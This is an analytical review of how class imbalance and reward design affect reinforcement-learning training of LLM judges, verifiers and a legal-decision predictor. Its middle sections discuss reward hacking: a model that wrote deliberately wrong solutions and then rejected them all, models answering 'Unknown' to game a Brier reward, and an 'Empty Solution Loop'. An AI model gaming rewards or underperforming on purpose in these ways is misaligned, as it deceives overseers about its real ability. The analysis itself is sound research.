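Each batch in *STEPWISER* holds 1,024 steps, each with a group of four verdicts. If the judge approves every step with probability 0.95, about 190 groups in a batch contain both verdicts, and at 0.99 only about 40 do. The judge can still learn from these mixed groups. When only one of the four verdicts rejects a wrong step, that verdict gets an advantage of +1.73, which strongly reinforces it. But if 56.5% of the labels are "correct", about 107 of the 190 mixed groups reward approval and 83 reward rejection, so the batch as a whole pushes the judge further towards approving.

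In the first experiments of Xiong and colleagues, the judge's outputs quickly lost their variety, especially with the larger model. Outputs in the same group of four gave the same verdict, so the updates vanished and performance stalled after about 200 training steps, a quarter of a full run. The stall does not prove that the judge was approving everything, because a judge that is sure of the right verdict on every step also produces unanimous groups. Unanimity does harm when the shared verdict is wrong, which for a judge that leans towards approval happens mostly on incorrect steps.

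Their remedy came from *DAPO* (2025), a refinement of GRPO. GRPO limits how far an update may raise the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word), usually to 1.2 times its previous value. *DAPO* points out that this hardly restricts a token with a probability of 0.9, but lets one with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower limit at 0.8, because relaxing it would let unlikely tokens disappear.

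Suppose the verdict is a single token and the judge rejects a step 5% of the time. Raising that rate to 50% takes at least 13 rounds of sampling and updating with the old limit and 10 with the new, looser one. In practice, the verdict also depends on the analysis before it, so these figures are only a guide. Xiong and colleagues show that the looser limit kept the outputs more varied and led to higher rewards.

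The looser limit does nothing for unanimous groups. *DAPO* uses another technique to discard these and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. With groups of four, this means generating about 5 groups for each mixed group when the judge approves with probability 0.95, and about 25 at 0.99. In *DAPO*'s experiments with a mathematical solver, adding this technique raised the score on contest problems from 42 to 50, whereas the looser limit had raised it from 36 to 38.

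### Why a small imbalance might do so much harm

If 56.5% of the labels are "correct", constant approval earns only 0.565. A judge that reads the steps does better if its rejection rate for wrong steps is more than 1.3 times its rate for correct ones (0.565 / 0.435), which is an easy standard to meet. The incentive to give a constant answer is therefore much weaker here than when 75% or 90% of solutions are wrong and a verifier is pushed towards rejection, and it does not obviously explain a loss of 12.6 points.

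The imbalance may have been larger than 56.5% suggests. That figure comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a threshold of 0.8. The ablation used the 7-billion-parameter judge, for which Xiong and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7. A lower threshold lets more steps pass, but they do not report the resulting share.

A small majority can also have a large effect because a judge that maximises its reward always guesses the more common label when it can't tell which is right. Suppose the judge can identify the right label for 40% of the steps and can only guess on the other 60%. With balanced labels, it gains nothing by favouring either answer on the unclear steps. If it approves half of them, it is right about 70% of the correct steps and 70% of the wrong ones. When 56.5% of the labels are "correct", its best policy is to approve every unclear step. It then accepts all the correct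 steps but catches only 40% of the wrong ones. Its expected reward rises only from 0.700 to 0.739, while the share of errors it misses doubles from 30% to 60%.

The scoring magnifies such a shift. In this example the judge's discrimination is 0.4 either way, but the harmonic mean of its two accuracies falls from 0.70 to 0.57. The same effect accounts for about half of the measured loss. With a plain average of the two accuracies on each subset of ProcessBench, the overall result falls from 60.8 to 54.3, a drop of 6.5 points instead of the 12.6 measured with the harmonic mean. A change in leniency alone does not explain the remaining 6.5 points. They may come from hard steps that the judge approves unanimously and so never learns from, but the ablation does not test this.

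Xiong and colleagues also removed the balancing under their other labelling rules. The average fell by 13.8 points with the any-success rule and by 12.5 with a third rule, which gives credit for progress as well as the chance of success. If the larger model's labels resemble the smaller one's, the any-success rule creates a much greater imbalance than the ratio rule, yet removing the balancing does almost the same harm under both. This fits better with the example of the unclear steps, where which label is in the majority matters more than the size of the majority, than with a pull that grows with the imbalance.

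Down-sampling also reduces the amount of data, but this is unlikely to explain the result. The smaller solver's work yielded about 3.46 million labelled steps, and a full run of 800 batches uses about 820,000. The judge would not run out of examples even after down-sampling, and the unbalanced judge had more to draw on. *Arbitrage* (2025) reports a similar result from training a router to decide when a larger model should redo a small model's step. In the raw data, steps that needed no redoing were about twice as common as those that did, and the router became overconfident that the small model's step was good enough. Balancing the classes improved its predictions even though it left fewer examples.

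Chance is harder to rule out, because Xiong and colleagues report only one score per setting. With 500 solutions in a group, the sampling error in accuracy is about 2 points, far less than the drop of 20 points or more on wrong answers. Variation between training runs could be larger, especially if the unbalanced runs were unstable. But accuracy fell by a similar amount under three labelling rules, so one bad run is an unlikely explanation.

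### Balancing in later judges

Other systems soon adopted balancing, often without testing its effect. *SCI-Verifier*, which appeared a month after *STEPWISER*, combines equal classes with *DAPO*'s filtering of unanimous groups. Its main ablations vary the training stages, the data and the use of reasoning but always keep the balancing, so they cannot show how much balancing contributes. *TIM-PRM* (2025), a judge of reasoning about images, keeps all its data and gives more weight to solutions that contain a wrong step, to stop the judge from always answering "Correct". Its training is supervised, so the weighting still has an effect after the judge's verdicts have become identical.

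A judge trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps may be too strict where most steps are correct. Xiong and colleagues suspect this of their any-success judge, which was only slightly more accurate on held-out steps than an ordinary classifier. *Judging by the Rules* (2025), which trains a model to check companies' statements on modern slavery, balances only the training set and keeps the natural class frequencies in the test set, so testing would reveal such a mismatch.

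In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) did measure the effect of balancing. Their judge is a guard that checks an AI agent's actions, such as sending a message or changing a file, before the agent carries them out. After supervised training, the guard was too strict, catching 91.1% of unsafe cases but passing only 69.3% of safe ones. Their version of GRPO multiplies each advantage by two weights. One corrects for the number of cases in each class, and the other favours whichever class the guard currently judges less accurately. They compared this version with plain GRPO and with two simpler remedies: showing the guard more safe cases and giving safe cases a fixed extra weight.

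| Training | Safe cases passed | Unsafe cases caught | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.3% | 91.1% | 0.60 |
| Plain GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 0.64 |
| More safe cases | 84.5% | 76.2% | 0.61 |
| Fixed extra weight | 85.4% | 77.5% | 0.63 |
| Weights that follow accuracy | 78.4% | 86.4% | 0.65 |

Plain GRPO reduced the bias here and did not collapse. The simpler remedies overcorrected and made the guard too lenient. Adaptive weights, which follow accuracy, avoid this because the extra weight shrinks as the gap closes. The guard discriminated almost equally well with plain GRPO and with adaptive weights, so balancing mainly changed how strict it was.

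That change still affected results in use. On AgentDojo, a test environment for agents under attack, the guarded agent completed 90.7% of ordinary tasks, up from 85.3%, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.9% to 1.2%.

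## A model trained both to solve and to criticise

Unlike the judges described so far, a model that judges its own solutions has direct control over how often each label occurs. If it writes more wrong solutions, "wrong" is the right verdict more often. Yang and colleagues trained such a model. When they rewarded only its verdicts, it wrote wrong solutions and labelled all of them wrong.

### Solutions, and critiques of those solutions

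Yang and colleagues' method samples from the model in two stages. In the first-order rollout, the model writes several solutions to a question. In the second-order rollout, it writes several critiques of one of those solutions, each ending in a verdict of right or wrong. A solution earns 1 if its answer matches the key, and a critique earns 0.7 if its verdict matches the label. Otherwise, each earns 0. The method then mixes solutions and critiques in the same group to compute the GRPO advantages.

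The researchers trained five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 16,000 mathematics problems. The base models often failed to write critiques in the required format, so the researchers first fine-tuned each model on 1,339 critiques written by GPT-5. They then compared training on solutions only, on critiques only, and on both. For the critique-only runs in this comparison, they prepared the solutions in advance, half of them right and half wrong. Their critique test also contains one right and one wrong solution per question.

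| Model | Solving: before | Solving: critiques only | Solving: solutions only | Solving: both | Judging: critiques only | Judging: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 59.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.3 | 21.7 | 40.4 | 43.2 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.1 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 33.9 | 57.0 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3 | 43.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.3 | 20.1 | 37.9 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

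Training on both solving and criticising gave the best solver and the best judge for all five models, though Yang and colleagues note that it converges more slowly and so needs more computation. The smallest judges are weak, since an accuracy of 57% on balanced data means a discrimination of only 0.14.

### Why it pays to write wrong solutions

Yang and colleagues then compared these fixed solutions with fresh ones, which Qwen2.5-7B wrote as it trained. When both solutions and critiques earned rewards, fresh solutions produced a better solver and a better judge. When only critiques earned rewards, fresh solutions did much worse than fixed ones. This was the run in which the model wrote wrong solutions and rejected them all.

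The arithmetic starts from the null floor. If a share p of the solutions is right, rejecting everything earns an average of 0.7 × (1 − p). With a fixed, balanced set of solutions this is 0.35, and nothing the model does can change it. With fresh solutions, p depends on the model:

1. Early in training p is low (about 0.1 when this model trained on both tasks). Constant rejection then earns 0.63, while a judge that is right 73.8% of the time on both classes earns 0.52. The reward therefore favours rejection, as it did for the verifiers trained on mostly wrong solutions.
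2. Once the model rejects nearly everything, each right solution it writes costs it 0.7, because the verdict on that solution will be wrong.
3. If p falls to 0, every rejection is right and the model earns 0.7 every time, which is the maximum.

The model can earn the same maximum reward at the other extreme, by solving every problem and accepting every solution. But a model that fails most problems can't do this, whereas it can easily write wrong solutions.

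Preparing the solutions in advance removes the incentive to solve badly because the model's own solving no longer affects the labels. Rewarding correct solutions also removes it, because the model then gets more reward for solving a problem than for rejecting a wrong solution. If the model rejects everything and writes one critique per solution, a wrong solution gets 0 for itself and 0.7 for its verdict, while a right solution gets 1 for itself and 0 for its verdict.

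*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sets a wider margin between the rewards for solving and for judging. Its model writes a proof and grades it in the same output, and the proof counts for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. A right proof therefore earns 0.76 even if the model marks it as worthless, while a wrong proof that the model marks as wrong earns at most 0.24.

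On hard questions, rewarding the solutions may not be enough to stop a model from writing bad ones that are easy to judge. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one model to write programs and to score pairs of them, with rewards for both tasks. They warn of an "Empty Solution Loop", in which the model writes empty or trivially wrong programs because these are easy to mark as wrong. Under GRPO, this could happen despite the reward for solving, because when every attempt at a question fails, that reward produces no update and so doesn't favour a serious attempt over an empty one. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues train the judge only on pairs that contain at least one correct program.

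### Deliberate or a side effect?

Yang and colleagues write that the model "deliberately generates incorrect responses" as a shortcut to the reward. The arithmetic shows that this strategy would increase the reward, but not that training could produce it. In the critique-only run, they updated the model on its critiques and discarded the solutions.

An update that followed the whole payoff would have two parts. The first would make a verdict more likely if it earned a high reward. The second would make a solution more likely if the verdicts on it earned high rewards, and only this part can reward the model for writing a wrong solution. The critique-only run leaves out the second part, so the model could learn from that run that "wrong" is a good verdict, but no update rewarded it for writing wrong solutions.

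A model can learn to answer wrongly when the reward for its confidence also applies to its answer. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to give an answer and a confidence in the same output, so the reward applied to both. One reward was the Brier score, which subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). An answer that is certain to be wrong therefore gets a perfect score if its stated confidence is 0. Under this reward, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on easy problems from the BigMath collection was 0.03%, compared with 95.4% when the reward was for correctness alone. Some of its answers were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

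Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove that adding 1 for a right answer removes this incentive. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states that chance honestly, the expected reward is

q − q × (1 − q) = q²,

which rises with q, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. The size of the added reward matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward is q − 2q × (1 − q) = q × (2q − 1). This is negative whenever q is below one half, so a surely wrong answer, which earns 0, beats an honest attempt at a hard question. With the doubled penalty, Tan and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of reading questions fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy ones and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones.

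Drift through shared weights is the more likely explanation for what happened in Yang and colleagues' run. The same parameters produce the solutions and the critiques, so an update that makes "wrong" a more likely verdict also changes how the model solves problems. For instance, if the model can earn the reward for a rejection without careful working, the updates may favour careless text in general. Worse solutions lower p, which strengthens the incentive to reject, and this loop can arise without the model planning it. In *RL Tango*, the solver and the verifier are separate models, so a collapsed verifier can harm the solver only through the rewards it gives.

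Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated this kind of spillover in a network small enough to compute every answer's probability exactly. The network learned to multiply single digits on 64 questions, with a faulty checker that also accepted one wrong answer per question. Before training, about 13% of the network's accepted answers to a typical question were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer on each question, training reduced this to 2.5%, because training on each of the other 63 questions made that answer less likely. When it accepted the same wrong answer everywhere, the figure ended at 16% on average but varied widely between runs. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own parameters, the effect of sharing a wrong answer almost disappeared.

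Shared weights can also have the opposite effect and make a model approve too much. This happened under plain training in *Soft-SVeRL*, where the model's own approval serves as its reward, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points over 400 steps.

But training on critiques of fresh solutions does not always damage the solver. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three Qwen2.5 models only for their verdicts on their own fresh solutions, for 1,000 steps. They dropped every question on which all the solutions were wrong and balanced the labels in each batch. They report no collapse. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 38.4% of the problems on six benchmarks, close to the 38.9% it reached after training on solving, and its solutions were about a quarter as long. So shared weights and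 fresh solutions are not enough to cause the failure. The result does not show whether drift or deliberate exploitation causes it, because balancing removes both the one-sided push towards "wrong" and the reward for creating more wrong solutions.

Training on a fixed set of solutions, written in advance by another model and, say, 90% wrong, could separate the effect of drift from that of the incentive. Training would still push the model towards rejecting solutions, but writing wrong solutions would not increase its reward for judging. If its solving deteriorated anyway, drift would be a sufficient explanation. The reverse experiment would use two separate copies of the model, one to solve and one to judge, and reward the solver whenever the judge's verdict is right. If the solver then learned to write wrong solutions, the incentive alone would be enough to explain the behaviour.

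The wrong solutions could also be examined. Sound working that ends in an altered answer would suggest that the model could still solve the problem, whereas drift would more likely produce poor working throughout. Yang and colleagues report neither experiment and do not analyse the wrong solutions in this way.

### Three treatments of unequal labels

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve and criticise jointly, rewarding both, and compared three ways of choosing and rewarding the critiques. Random sampling uses the model's solutions unfiltered, so most are wrong. Reweighting uses the same random sample but gives a larger reward for a correct verdict on the rarer class. Filtering drops any question whose solutions are all right or all wrong, and keeps one right and one wrong solution for each of the others.

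| Treatment | Solving accuracy | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.3 | 74.9 |
| Random sampling, reweighted | 58.0 | 77.4 |
| Filter | 59.3 | 78.6 |

Training on solutions alone gave a solving accuracy of 56.7%. Adding critiques of randomly sampled solutions raised this by only 0.6 points, while adding critiques of filtered solutions raised it by 2.6. Most of the improvement in solving from critique training therefore depended on how the researchers chose the solutions to criticise.

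The reweighted reward is 0.35 / p for accepting a right solution and 0.35 / (1 − p) for rejecting a wrong one. Its expected value is

p × TPR × 0.35 / p + (1 − p) × TNR × 0.35 / (1 − p) = 0.35 × (TPR + TNR).

The class shares cancel, leaving 0.7 times the balanced accuracy, so every null policy earns 0.35 whatever the value of p. In principle this would also remove the reward for writing wrong solutions, since constant rejection earns no more at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. Yang and colleagues did not report testing the reweighted reward in critique-only training.

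The paper also doesn't state whether the filter was on when the critique-only run failed. If the filter had worked as described, it should have blocked the exploit, because it would have left no critiques to reward on questions with only wrong solutions.

At p = 0.1, the reweighted reward gives 3.5 for accepting a right solution and 0.39 for rejecting a wrong one. The first is nine times the second and 3.5 times the reward for solving a problem. Such rare, large rewards make training noisier. For a judge that is right 75% of the time on both classes, the average reward is 0.525 with either reweighting or balanced data, but the variance is about 0.75 with reweighting and 0.09 with balanced data. Reweighting would therefore need about eight times as many critiques to estimate the average equally well. The difference almost disappears by p = 0.45, so the harm from noise would come early in training.

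Mixing solutions and verdicts in one group spreads the noise to the solver. It also keeps the weights from cancelling in the division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains five solutions, one of them correct, and five verdicts on various solutions: one correct acceptance, three correct rejections and one error. The table gives the advantages at p = 0.1.

| Output | Flat reward of 0.7 | Reweighted |
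|---|---|---|
| Right solution | +1.59 | +0.42 |
| Right acceptance | +0.82 | +2.86 |
| Right rejection | +0.82 | −0.17 |
| Wrong solution or wrong verdict | −0.98 | −0.55 |

With reweighting, the single acceptance dominates the group. The right solution gets about a quarter of its former advantage, and the update discourages the right rejections. These effects even out over many groups, because rejections fare better in groups without a right acceptance, but each update is less reliable. This may explain why the filter produced both a better solver and a better judge.

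The filter also removes a shortcut that reweighting leaves in place, and this difference could matter just as much. A hard question has mostly wrong solutions, so under random sampling a judge can do better than chance by reading the question and ignoring the solution. Reweighting balances the two classes overall, but not within each question. The filter gives each question one right and one wrong solution, so a judge can't predict the label from the question alone. The critique test has the same design, so the shortcut would not help there.

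The filter also limits the amount of critique training. With five samples at each stage, criticising every solution would produce 25 critiques for every 5 solutions. The comparison does not separate these effects. Chance may also contribute, since the gap between reweighting and the filter is only 1.3 points for solving and 1.2 for judging, and Yang and colleagues give one score per setting. The filter scored higher on all five benchmarks for both abilities, but all ten comparisons come from the same two training runs.

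### Paying more for one verdict

If unequal labels bias a judge through its rewards, unequal rewards should bias it even when the labels are balanced. Yang and colleagues used this effect to control how strict the judge is. In one version, a correct acceptance earned 0.6 and a correct rejection earned 0.8. In the other, they swapped the two amounts.

Suppose the judge assigns a solution a probability q of being right. In the first version, the expected reward is 0.6q for accepting and 0.8 × (1 − q) for rejecting, so accepting has the higher expected reward only if q is above 0.57. The threshold is 0.43 in the second version and 0.5 with equal rewards. The judge's verdict should therefore differ between versions only on solutions it is unsure about.

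As predicted, rewarding rejections more than acceptances raised the judge's precision (the share of accepted solutions that are right) and lowered its recall (the true positive rate), compared with equal rewards. Rewarding acceptances more did the opposite. Yang and colleagues give two examples of where this control is useful: disease screening, where missing a case is the more serious error, and recommendation systems, where precision matters more.

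These rewards also help gauge the pull from unequal labels. If the true positive and true negative rates trade off one for one, as in the analysis by Yang and colleagues, then on balanced data each unit of true positive rate gained changes the expected reward by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.1. A flat reward of 0.7 exerts the same pull when 43% of the solutions are right. At p = 0.1, the flat reward's pull is −0.56, more than five times as strong as the one Yang and colleagues introduced on purpose.

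A reward can also favour one verdict unintentionally. Because a judge can reach the right verdict by luck, Yang and colleagues tried a bonus for useful critiques. The model revises its solution using the critique, and if the revision is right, the critique receives an extra 0.7 if its verdict was "wrong" but only 0.1 if it was "right". If revisions succeed half the time after either verdict, accepting a solution gives the higher expected reward only when the solution has more than a 71% chance of being right. The bonus nevertheless improved both solving and judging on the MATH-500 benchmark, so any extra strictness did not cancel the benefit of rewarding useful critiques.

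## Prosecution decisions and the effect of changing class frequencies

Balancing the labels helps to keep a judge from collapsing, but the class frequencies in a balanced dataset usually differ from those in the cases it will judge. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, varied the frequencies while training a model to predict the decisions of Chinese prosecutors. (LJP stands for legal judgment prediction, the forecasting of court verdicts.) They concluded that training taught the model to repeat the favoured label without learning which cases should receive it, but their published scores support only part of this conclusion.

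### Four decisions, one of them very common

In China, prosecutors review a case before trial and decide whether to bring it to court. PDP-Bench, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues built, holds 4,630 of these decisions from 2014 to 2026. The model reads about the suspect, the procedure, the facts and the evidence, writes an analysis, and chooses one of four decisions:

- Prosecution sends the case to court.
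- Non-prosecution for insufficient evidence applies when the case cannot be proved. In one example, an official certified a relative's sheep farm for a subsidy it didn't qualify for, but prosecutors could not prove that the official meant to take the money.
- Statutory non-prosecution applies when the conduct is not a crime or the law rules out liability. A village officer falsified compensation records worth 47,550 yuan, but the offence in question starts at 60,000 yuan.
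- Discretionary non-prosecution applies when there was a crime but punishment is unnecessary. A driver who caused a fatal accident surrendered, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness.

The class sizes that best fit the reported precision, recall and accuracy are about 4,000 prosecutions, 100 cases of insufficient evidence, 45 statutory cases and 485 discretionary ones. With these sizes, a judge that always answered "prosecution" would be right about 86.4% of the time. Qwen3-8B, the open model that Lu and colleagues trained, scored slightly lower before training, at 86.0%. Of the seven other models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, only Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly beat the constant answer's score, with 87.0%. Lu and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at the scores for each class instead of overall accuracy.

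### Seven training sets

Lu and colleagues drew seven training sets of 2,000 cases each from a commercial legal database, excluding any cases in the benchmark. One set has 500 cases from each of the four classes. In each of the other six, one of the three non-prosecution classes is the target and makes up 40% or 55% of the cases, and the remaining classes share the rest equally. A set with a 55% target has 1,100 target cases and 300 from each other class. The share of prosecutions therefore falls from 25% in the balanced set to 15% in the sets with a 55% target, compared with 86% in the benchmark.

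Everything else stayed the same. The researchers trained with *DAPO* for about 60 updates, sampling eight outputs per case. A correct decision earned a reward of 1, a wrong one in the right format earned 0.1, and an output in the wrong format earned 0. The researchers then tested each trained model eight times on the whole benchmark. The table gives the F1 score for each target class.

| Target class | Untrained | 25% of training cases | 40% | 55% |
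|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Statutory | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Discretionary | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Balanced training improved performance on two of the three classes. Adding more target cases then made performance on the insufficient-evidence class much worse than before training. The discretionary class lost most of its gain but stayed slightly above its starting point.

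The training reward for these two classes rose with the target's share, reaching about 0.65 to 0.70 at 55%. A model could get most of this reward without reading the cases. Always giving the target label earns 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.595 at 55%, compared with 0.325 at 25%. A higher reward on the 55% set is therefore not evidence that the model judges better.

### A moved threshold or a lost ability

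F1 and precision depend on how common a class is, how readily the judge uses its label and how well the judge recognises it. To separate these effects, the next table adds the false positive rate, which is the share of all other cases that wrongly receive the label. It is calculated from the reported scores and the estimated class sizes. For insufficient evidence after training, a recall of 0.91 on an estimated 100 cases means 91 correct uses of the label. The F1 score of 0.143 implies about 1,170 uses in total, so about 1,080 of the other 4,530 cases, or 24%, received the label wrongly. A 10% error in a class size would change these rates by about a tenth of their value. Each cell compares the untrained model with the one trained at 55%.

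| Target class | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 0.24 → 0.91 | 0.64 → 0.08 | 0.3% → 24% | 0.24 → 0.67 |
| Statutory | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.10 | 0.4% → 3.9% | 0.27 → 0.39 |
| Discretionary | 0.16 → 0.95 | 0.37 → 0.14 | 3.2% → 68% | 0.13 → 0.27 |

Discrimination rose for every class, even where F1 fell by more than half, so the trained models did not become null policies. A model that added the label "insufficient evidence" at random until its false positive rate reached 24% would have found 42% of the true cases, whereas the trained model found 91%. The corresponding figures are 72% and 95% for the discretionary class, and 30% and 43% for the statutory class.

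But higher discrimination does not prove that the models learned anything either, because the untrained model was strict about giving these labels, and a strict judge can raise its discrimination just by becoming more lenient. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a measure called d′ that does not depend on strictness. The theory assumes that the judge forms an impression of each case and applies the label when the impression is strong enough. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width for target cases and for others, d′ is the distance between the two curves, and it stays the same wherever the judge sets its threshold. The calculation converts both rates into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve and subtracts one from the other.

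For insufficient evidence, the untrained model's rates of 24% and 0.3% convert to −0.71 and −2.75, so d′ is 2.0. After training, the rates of 91% and 24% convert to +1.34 and −0.71, so d′ is 2.1. By this measure, training greatly shifted the model's threshold for choosing this class but barely changed its ability to distinguish these cases from others. d′ rose from 0.9 to 1.2 for the discretionary class and fell from 2.1 to 1.6 for the statutory class.

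The result for insufficient evidence depends on the assumed bell curves. The odds ratio, which stays fixed when a judge's log-odds all shift by the same amount, falls from about 106 to 32, which would mean some ability was lost. For the other two classes the odds ratio agrees with d′, rising from 5.8 to 9.0 for discretionary cases and falling from about 100 to 19 for statutory ones. The loss in the statutory class may therefore be real. With its original d′, the model would have found about 28 of the 45 statutory cases at its new false positive rate, but it found about 19. Repeating the test eight times does not help much with so small a class, because each run reuses the same 45 cases.

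The results are similar for the coarser decision of whether to prosecute at all. With balanced training, the share of non-prosecution cases that the model recognised rose from about 22% to 41%, and the share of prosecution cases that it wrongly dropped rose from 3% to 11%. When discretionary cases made up 55% of the training data, the model recognised 94% of non-prosecution cases but wrongly dropped 70% of prosecution cases. In all three models, d′ is about 1.0. Only training with 55% insufficient-evidence cases lowered it, to about 0.6.

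### How much precision falls by arithmetic alone

Bayes' rule gives a label's precision from the share π of cases that belong to the class, the true positive rate (recall) and the false positive rate.

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If the model trained with 55% insufficient evidence has the same two rates on its training mix as on the benchmark, its precision at π = 0.55 is 0.55 × 0.91 / (0.55 × 0.91 + 0.45 × 0.24), or about 82%. In the benchmark, where π is about 0.022, its precision is 8%. Precision falls from 63% to 14% for the discretionary class, and from 93% to 10% for the statutory class. The training figures are approximate because the "other" cases are an even mix of three classes in training but mostly prosecutions in the benchmark, and the model may misclassify some of these classes more often than others.

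The fall from 82% to 8% can therefore happen without any change in the judge. But the untrained model reached 64% on the same benchmark, and training did cause the drop from 64% to 8% by making the judge far more willing to use the label.

The reward encourages this willingness because the best verdict depends on the class frequencies in training as well as on the evidence. In the balanced set, "insufficient evidence" and prosecution are equally common, so the judge should choose whichever the evidence favours. The 55% set has 1,100 "insufficient evidence" cases and 300 prosecution cases, so the judge should answer "insufficient evidence" unless the evidence favours prosecution by more than 3.7 to 1. The benchmark has 100 "insufficient evidence" cases and 4,000 prosecution cases, so there the judge should answer "insufficient evidence" only if the evidence favours it by more than 40 to 1.

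So a model trained on a balanced set also learns a prior, which is that all four decisions are equally frequent. Equal frequencies help in training because they remove the reward for a constant answer. On the benchmark, however, this prior is wrong by a factor of 40 for this pair of classes. Balanced training lowered Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy from 86.0% to 81.4%, although its F1 rose for two of the three rare classes.

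The two results are compatible because accuracy and F1 favour different thresholds. If the bell-curve assumption holds, a judge with a d′ of 2.05 can reach an F1 of about 0.43 for insufficient evidence by setting its threshold so that it wrongly gives that label to just over 1% of other cases. The model trained at 55% has about this d′ but scores 0.14. The balanced model scores 0.45, which is close to the best that changing the threshold alone would achieve.

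### Two explanations for the failures

Lu and colleagues explain the results for insufficient evidence and discretionary cases as an amplified prior. The untrained model already gives these labels often enough to earn some rewards. Each reward makes the model more likely to give the label again, and adding cases where the label is correct brings more rewards. The model can therefore earn rewards by giving the label more often, without learning the legal test behind it.

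The movement of the thresholds fits this account. But Lu and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast between a "label-output shortcut" and a discriminator, since the models used the labels much more selectively than chance. The scores show that training added little ability to recognise the target cases, and that the rise in recall gives a false impression of progress.

The label a model uses more often is also not always the one whose share of the training set was raised. In the run with 40% insufficient evidence, the model recommended some form of non-prosecution in about 2,600 cases. Its F1 for insufficient evidence was 0.22, so even if it found all 100 true cases, it used that label at most about 800 times. It must have used the other two non-prosecution labels at least 1,800 times, although each made up only 20% of its training set. A model that only copied its training frequencies would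 not do this. Lu and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, so differences between the 40% and 55% runs may partly reflect chance.

For the statutory class they propose a different failure, a "sparse-signal dead zone". The grounds for statutory non-prosecution include self-defence, an expired time limit and the suspect's age, and they say the untrained model almost never gives this answer unprompted. If none of the eight outputs for a case is right, none earns the full reward and the model gets no signal towards the right label. The training reward seems to fit this explanation, because it stayed around 0.45 whatever the share of statutory cases. When 55% of cases were statutory, the model could have earned much more, 0.595, by answering "statutory" every time.

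The untrained model's recall fits this explanation less well. The model answered 27% of statutory cases correctly, compared with 24% of insufficient-evidence cases and 16% of discretionary cases. If the training cases were similar, the 1,100 statutory cases in the 55% set would produce about 2,400 correct outputs among 8,800 on the first pass, which is hardly a lack of positive examples. Recall for insufficient evidence started lower and still rose to 91%.

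The explanation could still hold in another form, because the model learns only from cases on which its eight outputs differ. If the model recognised about a quarter of the statutory cases in all eight outputs and the rest in none, its average recall would be 27%, but it would learn nothing about the label. Lu and colleagues do not report how often the eight outputs disagreed, so this cannot be checked. Alternatively, the class may be too varied to learn in 60 updates, since learning to recognise self-defence does little to help the model recognise an expired time limit.

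Lu and colleagues conclude that reweighting the same reward further will not help and that training should reward the legal reasoning itself. They may be right about how to improve the model's ability, but much of the loss in precision comes from a misplaced threshold, which can be fixed with less effort.

### Correcting for a known shift

When the class frequencies in training and in use are both known, the standard correction follows from Bayes' rule. Multiply the judge's probability for each class by the ratio of the class's share in use to its share in training, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

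corrected probability of class y ∝ judge's probability of y × (share of y in use / share of y in training)

Suppose the judge trained on data with 55% "insufficient evidence" cases gives that decision a probability of 90% in some case. The table shows the result of the correction using the benchmark's class shares.

| Decision | Judge's probability | Share in training | Share in benchmark | Corrected probability |
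|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | 90% | 55% | 2.2% | 10% |
| Prosecution | 5% | 15% | 86.4% | 82% |
| Discretionary | 4% | 15% | 10.5% | 8% |
| Statutory | 1% | 15% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The correction changes the verdict to prosecution. The corrected verdict would be insufficient evidence only if the judge were more than 99% sure of that answer.

The correction assumes that cases within each class look the same in training and in use, and that the judge's probabilities are accurate for the training mix. The second assumption is a problem for a language model that writes an analysis before its verdict, because it may then assign nearly 100% probability to whatever the analysis concluded. Sampling several analyses and counting the verdicts gives a rougher probability, but if all the samples agree, the estimate is 100% and reweighting can't change it. For such a judge, it may be easier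 to set a threshold using a held-out sample whose class frequencies match those in use.

Developers could instead apply the same ratios to the rewards during training. On the balanced set, a correct "prosecution" would earn about 3.5 times the usual reward and a correct "insufficient evidence" about a twelfth of it. The expected reward would equal accuracy on the benchmark mix, so the judge could learn the best threshold, but always answering "prosecution" would again earn 86% of the maximum. Training on balanced data and correcting afterwards avoids this incentive.

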